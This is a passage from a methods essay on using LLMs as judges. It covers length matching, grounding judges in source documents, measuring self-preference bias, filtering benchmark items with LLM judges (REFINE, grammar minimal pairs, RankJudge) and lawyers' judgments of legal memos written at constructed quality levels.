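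Matching lengths is hard because models are bad at hitting a word count. Zarei and colleagues asked four models for summaries a tenth as long as the article. The share of first drafts within 10% of the target ranged from 60% for the best model to 7% for the worst. The researchers then had a program count the words and send each draft back with the exact error until the draft met the length requirement, allowing up to 100 attempts. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons in which the judge picked a winner before this correction, and 57% after it. Before the correction, winners were only about 13 or 14 words longer on average.

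Repeatedly revising texts to match their lengths can change what they cover, and texts of equal length can still contain different amounts of information. Matching also interferes with the quality differences being studied. An excellent memo cut to the length of an intermediate one may lose the exceptions that made it excellent, and an intermediate memo lengthened to match an excellent one may fill up with padding. If the judge can still tell length-matched levels apart, that's good evidence that they differ in more than length, but if it can't, the matching may have removed the difference.

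Making the lower-quality texts longer than the higher-quality ones is a tougher test, but it also risks changing the content. A researcher could learn more by generating every level at both a short and a long target length. Comparing levels at the same length estimates the effect of level, and comparing lengths within a level estimates the effect of length. This design needs twice as many texts, and it still can't show whether the extra words in a long answer deserve credit.

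Giving the judge the source documents addresses a different weakness, its inability to tell a true statement from a plausible one. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested whether three judges could detect unsupported claims. Their measure averages the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Every judge with the source beat every judge without it, although the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

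Extra text can also make a judge less accurate. Placing the right document among ten irrelevant ones made the judges miss an extra 2% to 5% of errors, while the most relevant 11% of the source was nearly as useful as the whole. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary removed most of the benefit of providing the article, perhaps because a judge can mistake a legitimate difference from the reference for an error. Kumar and colleagues selected the passages nearest to the claims under test, which works well for catching false statements but poorly for noticing omissions. Omissions account for much of the difference between an intermediate legal memo and an excellent one, so a judge of those memos probably needs more of the contract than a fact-checker would.

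## Does a judge favour its own style, and can that distort the check?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text, or text like its own, more than quality justifies. Counting how often a judge picks its own answer over another model's can't prove this bias, because its answers may be better. If a model writes the better answer in 80% of pairs and judges them perfectly, it will pick its own answer 80% of the time.

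A researcher therefore needs to know which answer was really better. Let *a* be the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better. Let *r* be the probability that the judge votes for its own answer in those pairs, and *u* the probability that it does so when its own answer is worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, write the judge's excess votes for itself as

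bias = (1 − *a*)*u* − *a*(1 − *r*).

The first term counts votes the judge's answers got but didn't deserve, and the second counts votes they deserved but didn't get. If *a* is 0.8, *r* is 0.9 and *u* is 0.4, both terms are 0.08 and the bias is zero. This judge picks itself as often as it should, yet when its own answer is worse, it still votes for it 40% of the time. Because the two errors can cancel out, recent studies concentrate on *u*.

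### Self-preference or confusion?

Two studies from 2025 measured answer quality independently of the judge. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues) used mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions, where a program can check which answer is right. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues) covered translation, truthfulness and general helpfulness, and used a majority vote of three other models to determine which answer was better.

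Roytburg and colleagues reran both experiments and found high values of *u*. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen 2.5 72B gave an average of 62% of its vote to its own wrong answers. But a model that gets a question wrong is probably also bad at judging answers to it, and may vote for a wrong answer no matter which model wrote it.

To separate confusion from self-preference, they added a control, the Evaluator Quality Baseline. For each question on which the judge's own answer lost to a reference answer, they found answers by other models that had lost to the same reference. They then measured how much more of its vote the judge gave to its own losing answer:

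| Judge and task | Vote for own losing answers | Vote for others' losing answers | Surplus (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, everyday instructions | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, everyday instructions | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

The study attributes an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to evaluator uncertainty. For a single judge and task, this share is the judge's vote for other models' losing answers divided by its vote for its own losing answers. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it is 32.7/37.6, or 87%. The 89.6% matches a simple average of these shares over the 50 combinations of judge and dataset outside news summarisation. The figure doesn't mean that 89.6% of judges are unbiased, or that 89.6% of a judge's votes for itself are deserved.

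The average also includes shares above 100%, from judges that preferred other models' losing answers to their own, such as Llama 3.2 3B, whose share on MMLU is 167%. Capping every share at 100% would lower the average to about 85%. Both averages hide low shares such as Gemma 2 9B's, where the control explains less than half of the vote. About half of the experiments still showed significant self-preference after the correction.

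The control explained nearly all of the measured self-preference in mathematics (99%), but less in translation (83%), everyday instructions (79%) and truthfulness (68%). Legal memos are closer to the open-ended tasks, so self-preference may not be negligible when checking them. The larger unexplained shares are also less certain, because other LLM judges decided which answers had lost on those tasks.

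A possible objection is that a judge may favour its own wrong answer because it repeats the mistake when judging, while other models make different mistakes. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test using only other models' answers that contained the same mistake, and the results were consistent with the original ones but less precise.

### Pairs of equal quality

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026; not the *JudgmentBench* team) instead compared answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers to the same question counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points.

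Each of the 20 models then acted as a judge, comparing its own answers with equally good ones by other models, in both orders. The researchers took the share of pairs in which the judge picked its own answer both times and subtracted a baseline measured on pairs in which it had written neither answer. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite tendency, picking its own answer in only 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229.

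Thirteen of the judges could reliably recognise a large difference in quality. Six of them clearly favoured their own text, four clearly disfavoured it, and three were close to neutral.

To test whether the equal pairs were really equal, three human experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of indistinguishable quality. The researchers chose hard cases with small differences in score. The human groupings matched the automatic scores on whether a pair was equal or unequal 79.8% of the time. That's respectable for hard cases, but some of the supposedly equal pairs may still differ in quality.

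The scores suggest the same. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, about twice the margin for calling two answers equal. If both overrate Claude's answers, the answers matched with Claude's would be better than Claude's, and Claude would seem to dislike its own text when it was judging correctly.

The baseline also corrects for less than Yang, Hu and colleagues claim. Their definition counts every pair of outside answers twice, once with each answer as the target. The baseline is therefore half the share of outside pairs on which the judge gives a consistent verdict, whatever the judge's tastes. This corrects for verdicts that depend on the order, but not for a general preference for, say, bulleted lists. A judge that likes lists and writes them would get a positive score without recognising its own work.

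It matters little for a separation check whether a judge recognises its own text or just favours text of that kind, because either can distort the win rate if the levels differ in style.

### Where the studies disagree

The two 2026 studies can reach opposite results for the same model. Roytburg and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers on MMLU a surplus of 23.3 points, while Yang, Hu and colleagues found that it had a bias of −0.151 on everyday questions.

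The findings also conflict on whether better models are more biased. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the surplus on MMLU rose steadily from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 19.3 for the 72-billion-parameter model. Across the 20 models in the equal-quality study, a model's answer quality had no clear relationship to its bias.

Some of this conflict probably arises because one study examines answers that a judge got wrong, and the other examines answers that are about as good as their rivals. A model could favour its own wrong answers without favouring its good ones. The tasks also differ, which may matter because Llama 3.3 70B had no surplus on mathematics questions even in the first study.

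A judge's developer doesn't reliably predict its self-preference either. The bias was +0.226 for DeepSeek-V3.2 but only +0.024 for an earlier version, DeepSeek-V3-0324. A researcher who needs to know a judge's self-preference has to measure it for that version, on texts similar to those being judged.

### When does the bias cancel out?

A liking for some style doesn't necessarily distort a comparison between quality levels. Suppose a judge's impression of a text is its quality plus *b* times its similarity to the judge's own style, where *b* is the strength of the bias. The probability that the higher-level text wins is then

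P = logistic(*g* + *b* × *d*), where logistic(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here *g* is the quality gap between the two texts, and *d* is how much more the higher-level text resembles the judge's style than the lower-level text does. If both texts resemble it equally, *d* is zero and the bias has no effect, however large *b* is.

With no bias, a gap of 0.4 gives a win rate of 60%, and a gap of 0.8 gives 69%. These happen to be close to GPT-5.4's win rates in the main legal study and in the separation check. But the same win rates can arise in other ways:

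| Quality gap (*g*) | Effect of style (*b* × *d*) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 69% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 69% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 69% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 60% |
| 0.8 | −0.4 | 60% |

A win rate of 69% is therefore compatible with a quality gap of 0.8, half that, or none at all.

If one model writes every level in the same style, *d* should be close to zero. The legal memos have this advantage because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all of them with the same layout rules. A judge that favours Claude's phrasing will favour it in the intermediate memos as well as the excellent ones.

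The cancellation fails if the recipe moves the lower levels away from the writer's usual style. Claude presumably tries to write well by default, so its excellent memos may be close to its normal style, while asking it for an intermediate memo may produce something more artificial. A researcher could test this by having Claude answer the same tasks without any quality profile and measuring which level those answers resemble most. Decoding methods like DeQrease carry a greater risk of this failure because they lower quality by making the model choose words it would normally avoid. Inserting a few errors into finished code barely changes its style, so *d* should stay small.

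The cancellation can also fail if different models write different levels. Suppose a GPT model writes the good answers, a Llama model writes the intermediate ones, and the true gap is 0.4. If each model's bias toward its own style is also 0.4, a GPT judge will report a win rate of 69% and a Llama judge will report 50%. A researcher using the GPT judge would conclude that the levels separate well, while one using the Llama judge on the same texts would conclude that they don't separate at all.

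Neither of the usual safeguards exposes a judge's bias towards its own style. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't reveal it, because the judge favours that style in either position. Judgements on same-level control pairs still split evenly, because the two texts in each pair come from the same recipe and are equally close to the judge's style on average.

### Claude judges on Claude's memos

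The main legal study offers a chance to look for self-preference, because Yang and colleagues ran their comparison with eight LLM judges, including two newer Claude models. Five of the judges had the following win rates when they compared memos from different levels. The last column converts each win rate into the total gap, *g* + *b* × *d*, that would produce it:

| Judge | Developer | Win rate | Implied total gap |
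|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 89.0% | 2.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 85.2% | 1.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 82.0% | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenAI | 70.2% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 59.9% | 0.40 |

Both Claude judges picked the higher level more often than the Google and OpenAI judges in the table, which could be due to self-preference. If the excellent memos are closest to Claude's natural style, a bias towards that style would make the Claude judges pick them more often.

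Gemini's result makes this explanation less convincing. The implied gap is 0.57 larger for Claude Opus 4.8 than for Gemini, and only 0.23 larger for Claude Sonnet 5. But Gemini's gap is about 1.1 larger than GPT-5.4's, though neither model comes from Anthropic. Something other than sharing a developer with the writer clearly has a large effect on these win rates, and it could also explain the Claude models' smaller leads over Gemini.

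One possible explanation is that Claude Opus 4.8 is simply better than Gemini at detecting when a memo has missed an exception. A stronger bias towards long answers would also raise the win rate on these memos.

A third possibility is that the writer and the judge interpret the quality instruction in the same way. Claude Opus 4.6 had to infer what the undefined grades meant, and a later Claude model, with similar training, may apply similar standards for an excellent legal memo. It would then detect the intended difference easily, even if it didn't prefer Claude's phrasing. The high win rate would then show that the instruction worked as Claude interpreted it, but not that lawyers would care about the difference.

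Claude Sonnet 4.5's dislike of its own text in the equal-quality study is weak evidence against self-preference here. Sonnet 4.5 is older than either Claude judge, and short answers about showerheads have little in common with legal memos. A judge's dislike of its own style also doesn't guarantee a lower win rate. In the model above, if *b* is negative and the excellent memos are less like the judge's normal style than the intermediate ones, the effect of style is positive.

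The rubric scores don't settle whether the judges favour their own style either. When the same judges scored each memo against the expert rubrics, Claude Opus 4.8 favoured the higher level only 46.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 only 44.6%, while Gemini did so 53.3% of the time, with ties counting as half. A strong general liking for the style of the excellent memos might have raised the Claude judges' scores for them, but yes-or-no criteria leave little room for taste.

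A better test would have Claude, Gemini and GPT models each write all three levels from the same prompt, and have each of them judge every set. If Claude judges did best on every set, ability would be the likely explanation. If each judge did best on memos from its own developer's models, self-preference or a reading of the instruction shared by writer and judge would be more likely.

The same material would allow a direct measurement of self-preference. Take pairs with one excellent memo by Claude and one by Gemini. If the two judges perceive quality in the same way, their implied gaps in favour of Claude's memo are

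Claude as judge: *q* + *c*

Gemini as judge: *q* − *m*

where *q* is the true difference in quality, *c* is Claude's liking for Claude's style and *m* is Gemini's liking for Gemini's. Subtracting the second from the first leaves *c* + *m*, without anyone having to know which memo is better. If the Claude judge picked Claude's memo 69% of the time and the Gemini judge picked it 50% of the time, the two likings would add up to 0.8. The result wouldn't show how much each judge contributes. It also wouldn't prove that either judge's verdicts on Claude's own three levels are distorted, because that depends on whether the levels differ in style.

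### Choosing judges and rewriting texts

The easiest remedy is to use a judge from a developer whose models wrote none of the texts. Yang and colleagues did this by having GPT-5.4 check Claude's memos. This prevents the judge from favouring text it wrote itself, but GPT-5.4 may still favour a style that happens to match one level better than another.

It is also easy to miss that a judge is related to a model it scores. Yang, Hu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as one of their two scorers, and it scored answers from two Gemma models. Google developed all three, although Yang, Hu and colleagues state that they kept the scoring models' families out of the set of models under test.

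Averaging the win rates of several judges can cancel out their style preferences if those preferences differ. With a true gap of 0.4 and style effects of 0.4, 0 and −0.4, three judges would have win rates of 69%, 60% and 50%. The average is about 60%, the same as for an unbiased judge. If all three had a style effect of 0.4, each would have a win rate of 69%, and the researcher would probably take their agreement as confirmation that this figure was correct.

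Judges from different developers quite plausibly share tastes, since developers train their models on similar text and often on similar human preferences. For example, four of Soumik's five judges, from more than one developer, favoured headings and bullets. In the equal-quality study, the scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rank correlation of 0.66. Some of that agreement presumably reflects quality, but some may reflect shared preferences, and the correlation can't separate the two.

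A majority vote among judges is a reasonable way to decide which answer in a pair is better, and *Beyond the Surface* used one with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. But pooling votes exaggerates the separation between quality levels, so a separation check should report each judge's win rate instead. If those rates vary as widely as they did on the legal memos, that suggests the result depends heavily on the choice of judge.

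Another approach is to have a model that is neither writer nor judge paraphrase every answer, so that all levels end up in roughly the same style and *d* shrinks. Researchers have tried this on reading-comprehension questions, using synonyms and paraphrases to disguise who wrote an answer. But when Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same kind of questions, two of the three judges had no surplus for their own answers in the first place. A fall in the raw rate of self-votes after paraphrasing would therefore be poor evidence that paraphrasing had removed self-preference.

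Paraphrasing is also risky for legal text. Dropping "unless the parties agree otherwise" changes the advice, and a capable paraphraser may improve the reasoning in an intermediate memo, narrowing the gap that the check is meant to detect. Even a faithful paraphrase keeps the same points in the same order, so a judge that shares the writer's idea of a good memo would still have an advantage.

Changing the judge's prompt has had mixed results. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reported that judges favoured their own worse answers less when they reasoned step by step before voting. Under the Evaluator Quality Baseline, the benefit was inconsistent, and self-preference seemed to increase in Qwen models. Yang, Hu and colleagues had judges choose a winner on each of relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. This cut self-preference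 by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. The cut was 69.9% in LongCat-Flash-Chat, so the other three typically benefited much less.

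## Should texts that fail the check be removed?

Yang and colleagues used their separation check to describe their material. GPT-5.4 compared 200 pairs of memos, which covered at most 400 of the 4,500 answers, and the result shows only that excellent memos tend to beat good ones on average. A researcher can also have a judge compare every item and delete the ones that come out in the wrong order. In the legal check, this would have removed the 31 pairs in which GPT-5.4 didn't rate the excellent memo above the good one.

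Removing texts that fail the check requires a much more accurate judge than reporting a win rate does. A win rate can be informative even if many individual verdicts are wrong, and a reader can see from a rate of 69% that the separation is modest. Filtering relies on each verdict separately, and it removes the failed pairs that showed how modest the separation was. If the same judge compares the remaining pairs again, its win rate will be close to 100% even if its verdicts are unreliable.

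### REFINE's two-way filter

Fandina and colleagues filter everything. Each item in REFINE is a triplet, i.e. one input with a high-, a middle- and a low-quality output, and it goes through four steps:

1. A forward evaluator, which is an LLM, reads the input and one output and scores the output from 0 to 100. For summaries of COBOL programs, it starts at 100 and deducts points, e.g. 3 for each missing input or output file and 5 for each error.
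2. A reverse evaluator takes the output as given and scores how well the input matches it, on the same scale. A summary that skips half the program should lose points here, because the code then contains things the summary never mentions.
3. The two scores are averaged.
4. The triplet stays only if average(high) ≥ average(middle) ≥ average(low).

The filter removed a lot of material, especially where the researchers had made the lower levels with their DeQrease decoder:

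| Task | Triplets before | Triplets after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, coarse levels | 285 | 147 | 52% |
| Summaries, fine levels | 285 | 138 | 48% |
| Translation into Java | 241 | 174 | 72% |
| COBOL with inserted errors | 300 | 234 | 78% |

These rates don't show whether the discarded triplets were really out of order or the evaluators misread them.

Because step 4 uses ≥, equal scores pass. A triplet with averages of 80, 80 and 80 stays in the benchmark even though its scores show no difference. Other triplets pass by chance. If three outputs are interchangeable and their scores are random, the scores will fall in the intended order one time in six. If every coarse summary triplet either has a clear order and always passes, or is interchangeable and passes one time in six, then about 28 of the 147 that passed, nearly a fifth, did so by chance.

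REFINE is stricter with the evaluators it tests. For *n* inputs with *k* quality levels each, an evaluator's alignment score is

A = (1/*n*) Σₓ [number of pairs *u* < *v* with s(x, oᵤ) > s(x, oᵥ)] / C(*k*, 2),

where oᵤ is the output at level *u*, level 1 is the best, and s is the evaluator's score. With three levels there are three pairs, so an evaluator that scores a triplet 5, 5 and 3 gets two thirds. The strict inequality has a good reason. If ties counted as correct, an evaluator that gave every text the same score would get a perfect 1. Under REFINE's rule it gets 0, while random scores without ties get 0.5 on average.

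The two rules treat ties inconsistently, though. A triplet can enter the benchmark on a tie, but an evaluator that reports the same tie loses points. The candidates also score from 1 to 7, and the fine gap between the top and middle summaries was 7.3 points out of 100, less than half a step on that scale. Whole-number scores would therefore often tie even if the evaluator detected the difference.

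### Filter models among the winners

Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model that Fandina and colleagues tested as a judge, failed on all three tasks. DeepSeek Coder, a specialist programming model, did surprisingly badly on summaries and translation. Over the project, the researchers report using REFINE to raise alignment from below 0.7 to above 0.9 on some tasks.

The top three candidates on the coarse summaries used Llama 3 405B, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek-V3. The first two of these models had also filtered those summaries. They are much larger than the 3B model and may well have won anyway, but the test can't establish that, because it contains only triplets they had already put in the right order (or tied).

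After studying the failures, the researchers rewrote the prompts, and two of the three candidates improved on the fine levels. The new prompt is nearly a copy of the filter's forward prompt, with "deduct 3 points" changed to "deduct 3%". It also allows decimals, which should reduce ties. So the candidates may have become better judges, or they may have scored higher because they now applied the rules used to select the test items.

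Fandina and colleagues argue that the filter is roughly ten times as sensitive as the candidates, and so doesn't depend on their quirks. A finer scale does let a model report small differences, but only those it can detect.

A toy example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that in 100 pairs, the text from the higher level is really better in 80 and really worse in 20. A judge picks the truly better text 70% of the time. It therefore agrees with the intended order in 56 of the 80 sound pairs and, by mistake, in 6 of the 20 faulty ones. Filtering with this judge keeps those 62 pairs. Here is how often three evaluators would match the intended order:

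| Evaluator | All 100 pairs | The 62 kept pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect evaluator | 80% | 90% |
| The filter's own judge | 62% | 100% |
| An equally accurate judge with unrelated mistakes | 62% | 66% |

Filtering raised the share of correct labels from 80% to 90%. But it also made the judge used for filtering score higher than a perfect evaluator, and made two equally good judges look 34 points apart.

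Medical researchers call this problem incorporation bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that it arises when a test is part of the standard used to grade it, for instance when the standard is the diagnosis of a doctor who has seen the test result. The test then looks more accurate than it is. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* simulated comparisons of two tests against a flawed standard. The standard badly distorted the difference in accuracy between the tests only when one test shared the standard's errors and the other didn't.

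LLMs share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors. If the medical result carries over, filtering texts with an LLM may distort comparisons between LLM judges only moderately, but distort comparisons between LLM judges and people much more.

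Using a panel of judges as the filter helps less than one might expect, because the judges' errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. By the design-effect formula, those ten judges are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges.

### What an LLM filter did to grammar benchmarks

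*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) provides the best direct evidence on what such a filter removes. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, where only one sentence is meant to be acceptable. As with quality levels, the label comes from how someone made the pair, and speakers may disagree with it.

Tang and Qu used 348 pairs from BLiMP, an English benchmark, each judged by about 20 people, and 1,693 pairs from a Quebec French counterpart, each judged by 12 native speakers. They counted a label as rejected if no more than half the people chose the intended sentence, which happened for 19 English and 112 French pairs. Three LLMs (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna) then validated every pair, once by choosing between the sentences and once by rating each sentence separately from 1 to 5.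 The English results were:

| Validator | Agreement with the human majority | Rejected labels caught |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 87% | 47% |
| Majority of five people | 93% | 44% |
| LLMs choosing a sentence | 94–95% | 9–20% |
| LLMs rating sentences | 81–90% | 38–52% |

The LLMs that chose a sentence agreed with the majority more often than five people did, yet missed most of the bad labels. This is possible because people accepted about 95% of the labels, so a validator that approved everything would agree with the majority about 95% of the time without catching any bad labels. The catch rates are rough because only 19 labels were rejected. On the French pairs, the same LLMs did better, catching 38% to 46% of the bad labels, compared with 50% for one person.

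Tang and Qu next asked which *good* pairs a filter would remove. They tested ten small open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and counted a model as correct on a pair if it gave the intended sentence the higher probability. Their main filter flagged a pair unless Gemini rated the intended sentence higher, so it also flagged ties, which REFINE's rule passes. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the models' accuracy was 18.9 points lower on the flagged pairs than on the rest (95% interval 15.8 to 22.1). That figure combines English and French, and most of the flagged pairs were French. On the English pairs alone, the difference was 15.7 points.

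Removing texts that an LLM flags can also remove evidence that models differ from native speakers. In one French pair, 11 of the 12 native speakers preferred a sentence about a painter's *matériaux* to one about the painter's *médiums*, while eight of the ten tested models preferred *médiums*. All seven LLM validators (three models with two methods each, plus a panel) flagged the pair, so an LLM filter would delete it.

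People also tend to flag hard pairs, so some of the effect is not specific to LLMs. In a follow-up analysis, the good pairs that one person flagged were 13.7 points harder for the models, and those flagged by a majority of three people were 21.7 points harder. The main filter's gap was clearly larger than the gap for one person but about the same as the gap for the majority of three. When the LLMs chose between sentences, they flagged fewer pairs, but these were even harder.

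Deleting everything the main filter flagged raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting as many random pairs left it unchanged. In French, the filter removed 426 pairs, only 85 of which people had also rejected, and kept 27 that people had rejected. The models scored 3.4 points higher on the French pairs filtered this way than on those filtered by people. On the English pairs, their average score was the same with either method.

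The ranking of the ten models barely changed, with at most 2 of the 45 pairs swapping places. A later test on Dutch sentences, with the method fixed in advance, gave a gap of 13.4 points. Average scores again did not differ between LLM and human filtering.

### From grammar to quality levels

The basic mechanism does carry over, because it is arithmetic. Removing pairs where the judge disagrees with the intended quality order will remove some sound pairs that the judge got wrong. Any evaluator that would have made the same mistakes then scores higher.

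The size of the effect may not carry over to constructed quality levels. Tang and Qu measured the probabilities that small models assign to short sentences, which is a very different task from having a frontier model compare two legal memos. Wrong labels may also be much more common among constructed quality levels than among the grammar pairs, of which people rejected 5% to 7%. If so, a larger share of the texts a filter removes will be mislabeled.

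The stable rankings are the least safe finding to carry over, because none of the three validators was among the ten models tested, whereas REFINE also tested its filter models. Filtering quality levels could also strengthen the wrong cues. If the judge favors texts with headings, it will tend to keep the pairs in which the higher-level text has more of them, and headings will then predict the level better than before. Nobody seems to have measured this, but it would be easy to compare the surface features of the kept and deleted pairs.

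### Verifying a planned flaw

It is easier for an LLM to check a text for a specified flaw than to decide which of two texts is better. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this. Each item in the benchmark is a pair of conversations about the same document, one of which has a single planned flaw in one turn. The seven kinds of flaw include refusing a question that the document answers, contradicting an earlier turn, and burying the answer in a muddled paragraph.

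GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations and also verified them, with the intended flaw and its location in the prompt. It made three checks:

- Coherence: the outline of the conversations fits the planned flaw and the document.
- Adherence: the flaw appears in the planned turn and nowhere else, and the better conversation handles the same situation properly.
- Grounding: the document supports every factual claim outside the flawed turn.

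This reduces the circularity, because the verifier can confirm a flaw that it would have missed in a blind comparison. But a verifier told to expect a flaw may find one too easily.

Of 1,200 pairs, 821 passed. Twenty-one judges then had to name the better conversation, the flawed turn and the kind of flaw. The researchers dropped 118 pairs on which every judge was right or every judge was wrong, since such pairs can't help to rank the judges. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model that treats each judge's attempt at a pair as a match between the two, so a pair is rated as harder when strong judges get it wrong. They audited 120 of the remaining 703 pairs by hand and removed the 17 they found ambiguous or wrong. Finally, they cut the hardest 5%, which left 652 pairs.

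The paper makes the final cut because the bad labels in the audit were concentrated among the hardest pairs. That is plausible, but the auditors were the researchers themselves, and their software showed them every judge's verdict. They were also told to start with the pairs that most judges had missed. Radiologists call a related problem diagnostic review bias, in which someone who knows that a test was positive searches harder for the disease. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the 120 pairs were a random sample or came from a suspicious subset.

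A second piece of evidence is that a small model trained on the hardest fifth of the pairs was less than half as accurate as one trained on the easiest 60%. Bad labels would explain this, but so would a small model's inability to learn from hard examples. The cut barely changed the ranking of the judges, since the rankings with and without it had a rank correlation of at least 0.997.

The verifier had a much larger effect on which kinds of flaw survived. At the end, 82% of the pairs with an unnecessary refusal remained, but only 17% of those with a disorganised answer. The adherence check alone removed 130 of the 174 disorganised pairs. Disorganisation, unlike refusal, is a matter of degree, and Tang and colleagues found that the verifier often rejected an answer as too clear to count as disorganised. The share of disorganised pairs fell from 14.5% of the generated pairs to 4.6% of the final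 set.

Constructed levels of legal quality differ mostly by degree, in qualities such as depth, clarity and nuance. A filter would therefore probably keep more of the memos with a blatant omission than of those that are only slightly less thoughtful. That slight difference separates good memos from excellent ones, and it is the one a researcher most needs to test.

### The case for filtering

Keeping every text can also do harm, because if a "good" memo is really better than the "excellent" one, an evaluator that notices this loses a point. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes the same harm in a well-known set of human preferences, where wrong labels penalise models for choosing the better answer. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to find suspicious labels in seven benchmarks, and 95% of the 200 most suspicious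 were wrong or subjective.

Wrong labels can account for most of the hardest items in a benchmark. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) examined the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a picture-recognition benchmark that people have since relabelled. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, but among the images that all 66 of the main classifiers got wrong, 61% were. Only 11% of those images were the hard cases a benchmark builder would want, correctly labelled pictures of a single object. So when every judge rejects the intended order of two memos, that order may well be wrong.

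*RARE* (2026), a benchmark for document search, filters aggressively and argues that losing valid items is better than keeping flawed ones. Eight researchers checked a sample of its LLM filters' decisions by hand. The filters caught 84% to 90% of the flawed items in the sample, but only 51% to 58% of the items they rejected were flawed. Half the sample came from rejected items, so the filters would catch a smaller share of the flawed items in a pool where they reject fewer than half.

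*RARE*'s argument is good if valid items are lost at random. The grammar study suggests that the lost items are disproportionately those on which models fail and people don't, and in that case extra data can't make up for the loss.

The two sides are easier to reconcile if the judge only flags items and a person decides what to remove. Tang and Qu recommend this for grammar pairs. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the same approach for faulty test questions, with experts reviewing an LLM's first verdict. For the legal memos, a lawyer would have had to read the 64 of 200 pairs that failed GPT-5.4's check, plus a sample of those that passed, since some of the passing pairs will be wrongly ordered.

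The sample should also include rejected items. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), two experts checked 100 items from each of two LLM-filtered pipelines and found that the intended order generally held. This is reassuring about the items that passed the filters, but it doesn't show which items were wrongly removed.

Some deletions don't need a quality judge. A program can find memos that break off in mid-sentence, and the AXIOM benchmark ran its code against tests. If half the items fail, as with REFINE's summaries, fixing the generation method probably makes more sense than keeping the half that passes a model's check.

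A researcher who has to filter without experts can at least exclude the filter's model from the evaluators being compared, and report every evaluator's results on both the full and the filtered set. In the toy example, the perfect evaluator scores highest on the full set, but the judge used for filtering scores highest on the filtered set. A similar reversal in real results would strongly suggest that the filter had favoured evaluators resembling itself.

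## Do human experts see the same levels, and what does recovering them show?

Yang and colleagues recruited 51 practising lawyers to judge the legal memos. Eleven worked at two large US firms and took part pro bono, and the other 40 came through Snorkel AI, a company that supplies expert-labelled data. Their experience ranged from 3 to 35 years, with a median of 10.

Each lawyer got the 30 tasks in random order. For each task, the software drew one excellent, one good and one intermediate memo. The lawyer either compared all three pairs or scored each memo against a rubric that legal experts had written for the task. The two methods alternated, so no lawyer used both on the same task. Lawyers could skip tasks outside their field. They couldn't declare a tie between two memos, and had instructions to follow a slight preference "even if it feels like a coin toss".

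This produced 1,530 comparisons and 1,539 rubric scores:

| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation per task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Tasks with good above intermediate | 93% | 60% |
| Tasks with excellent above good | 83% | 53% |
| Median time | 1.9 minutes per pair | 4.7 minutes per memo |

The rubric win rate is the share of pairs in which the higher-level memo got more points, with ties counting as half. The win rates differ by 12.7 percentage points (95% interval 6.7 to 18.6). The correlations differ far more, largely because pooling many votes turns a modest preference into a nearly perfect ranking.

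So the lawyers saw the levels, at least when comparing memos. But three comparisons at the median speed take about six minutes, which isn't long for three memos of several pages each. Many lawyers were probably skimming, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the time saved may partly reflect shortcuts such as favouring the longer memo.

### How far did the lawyers agree with each other?

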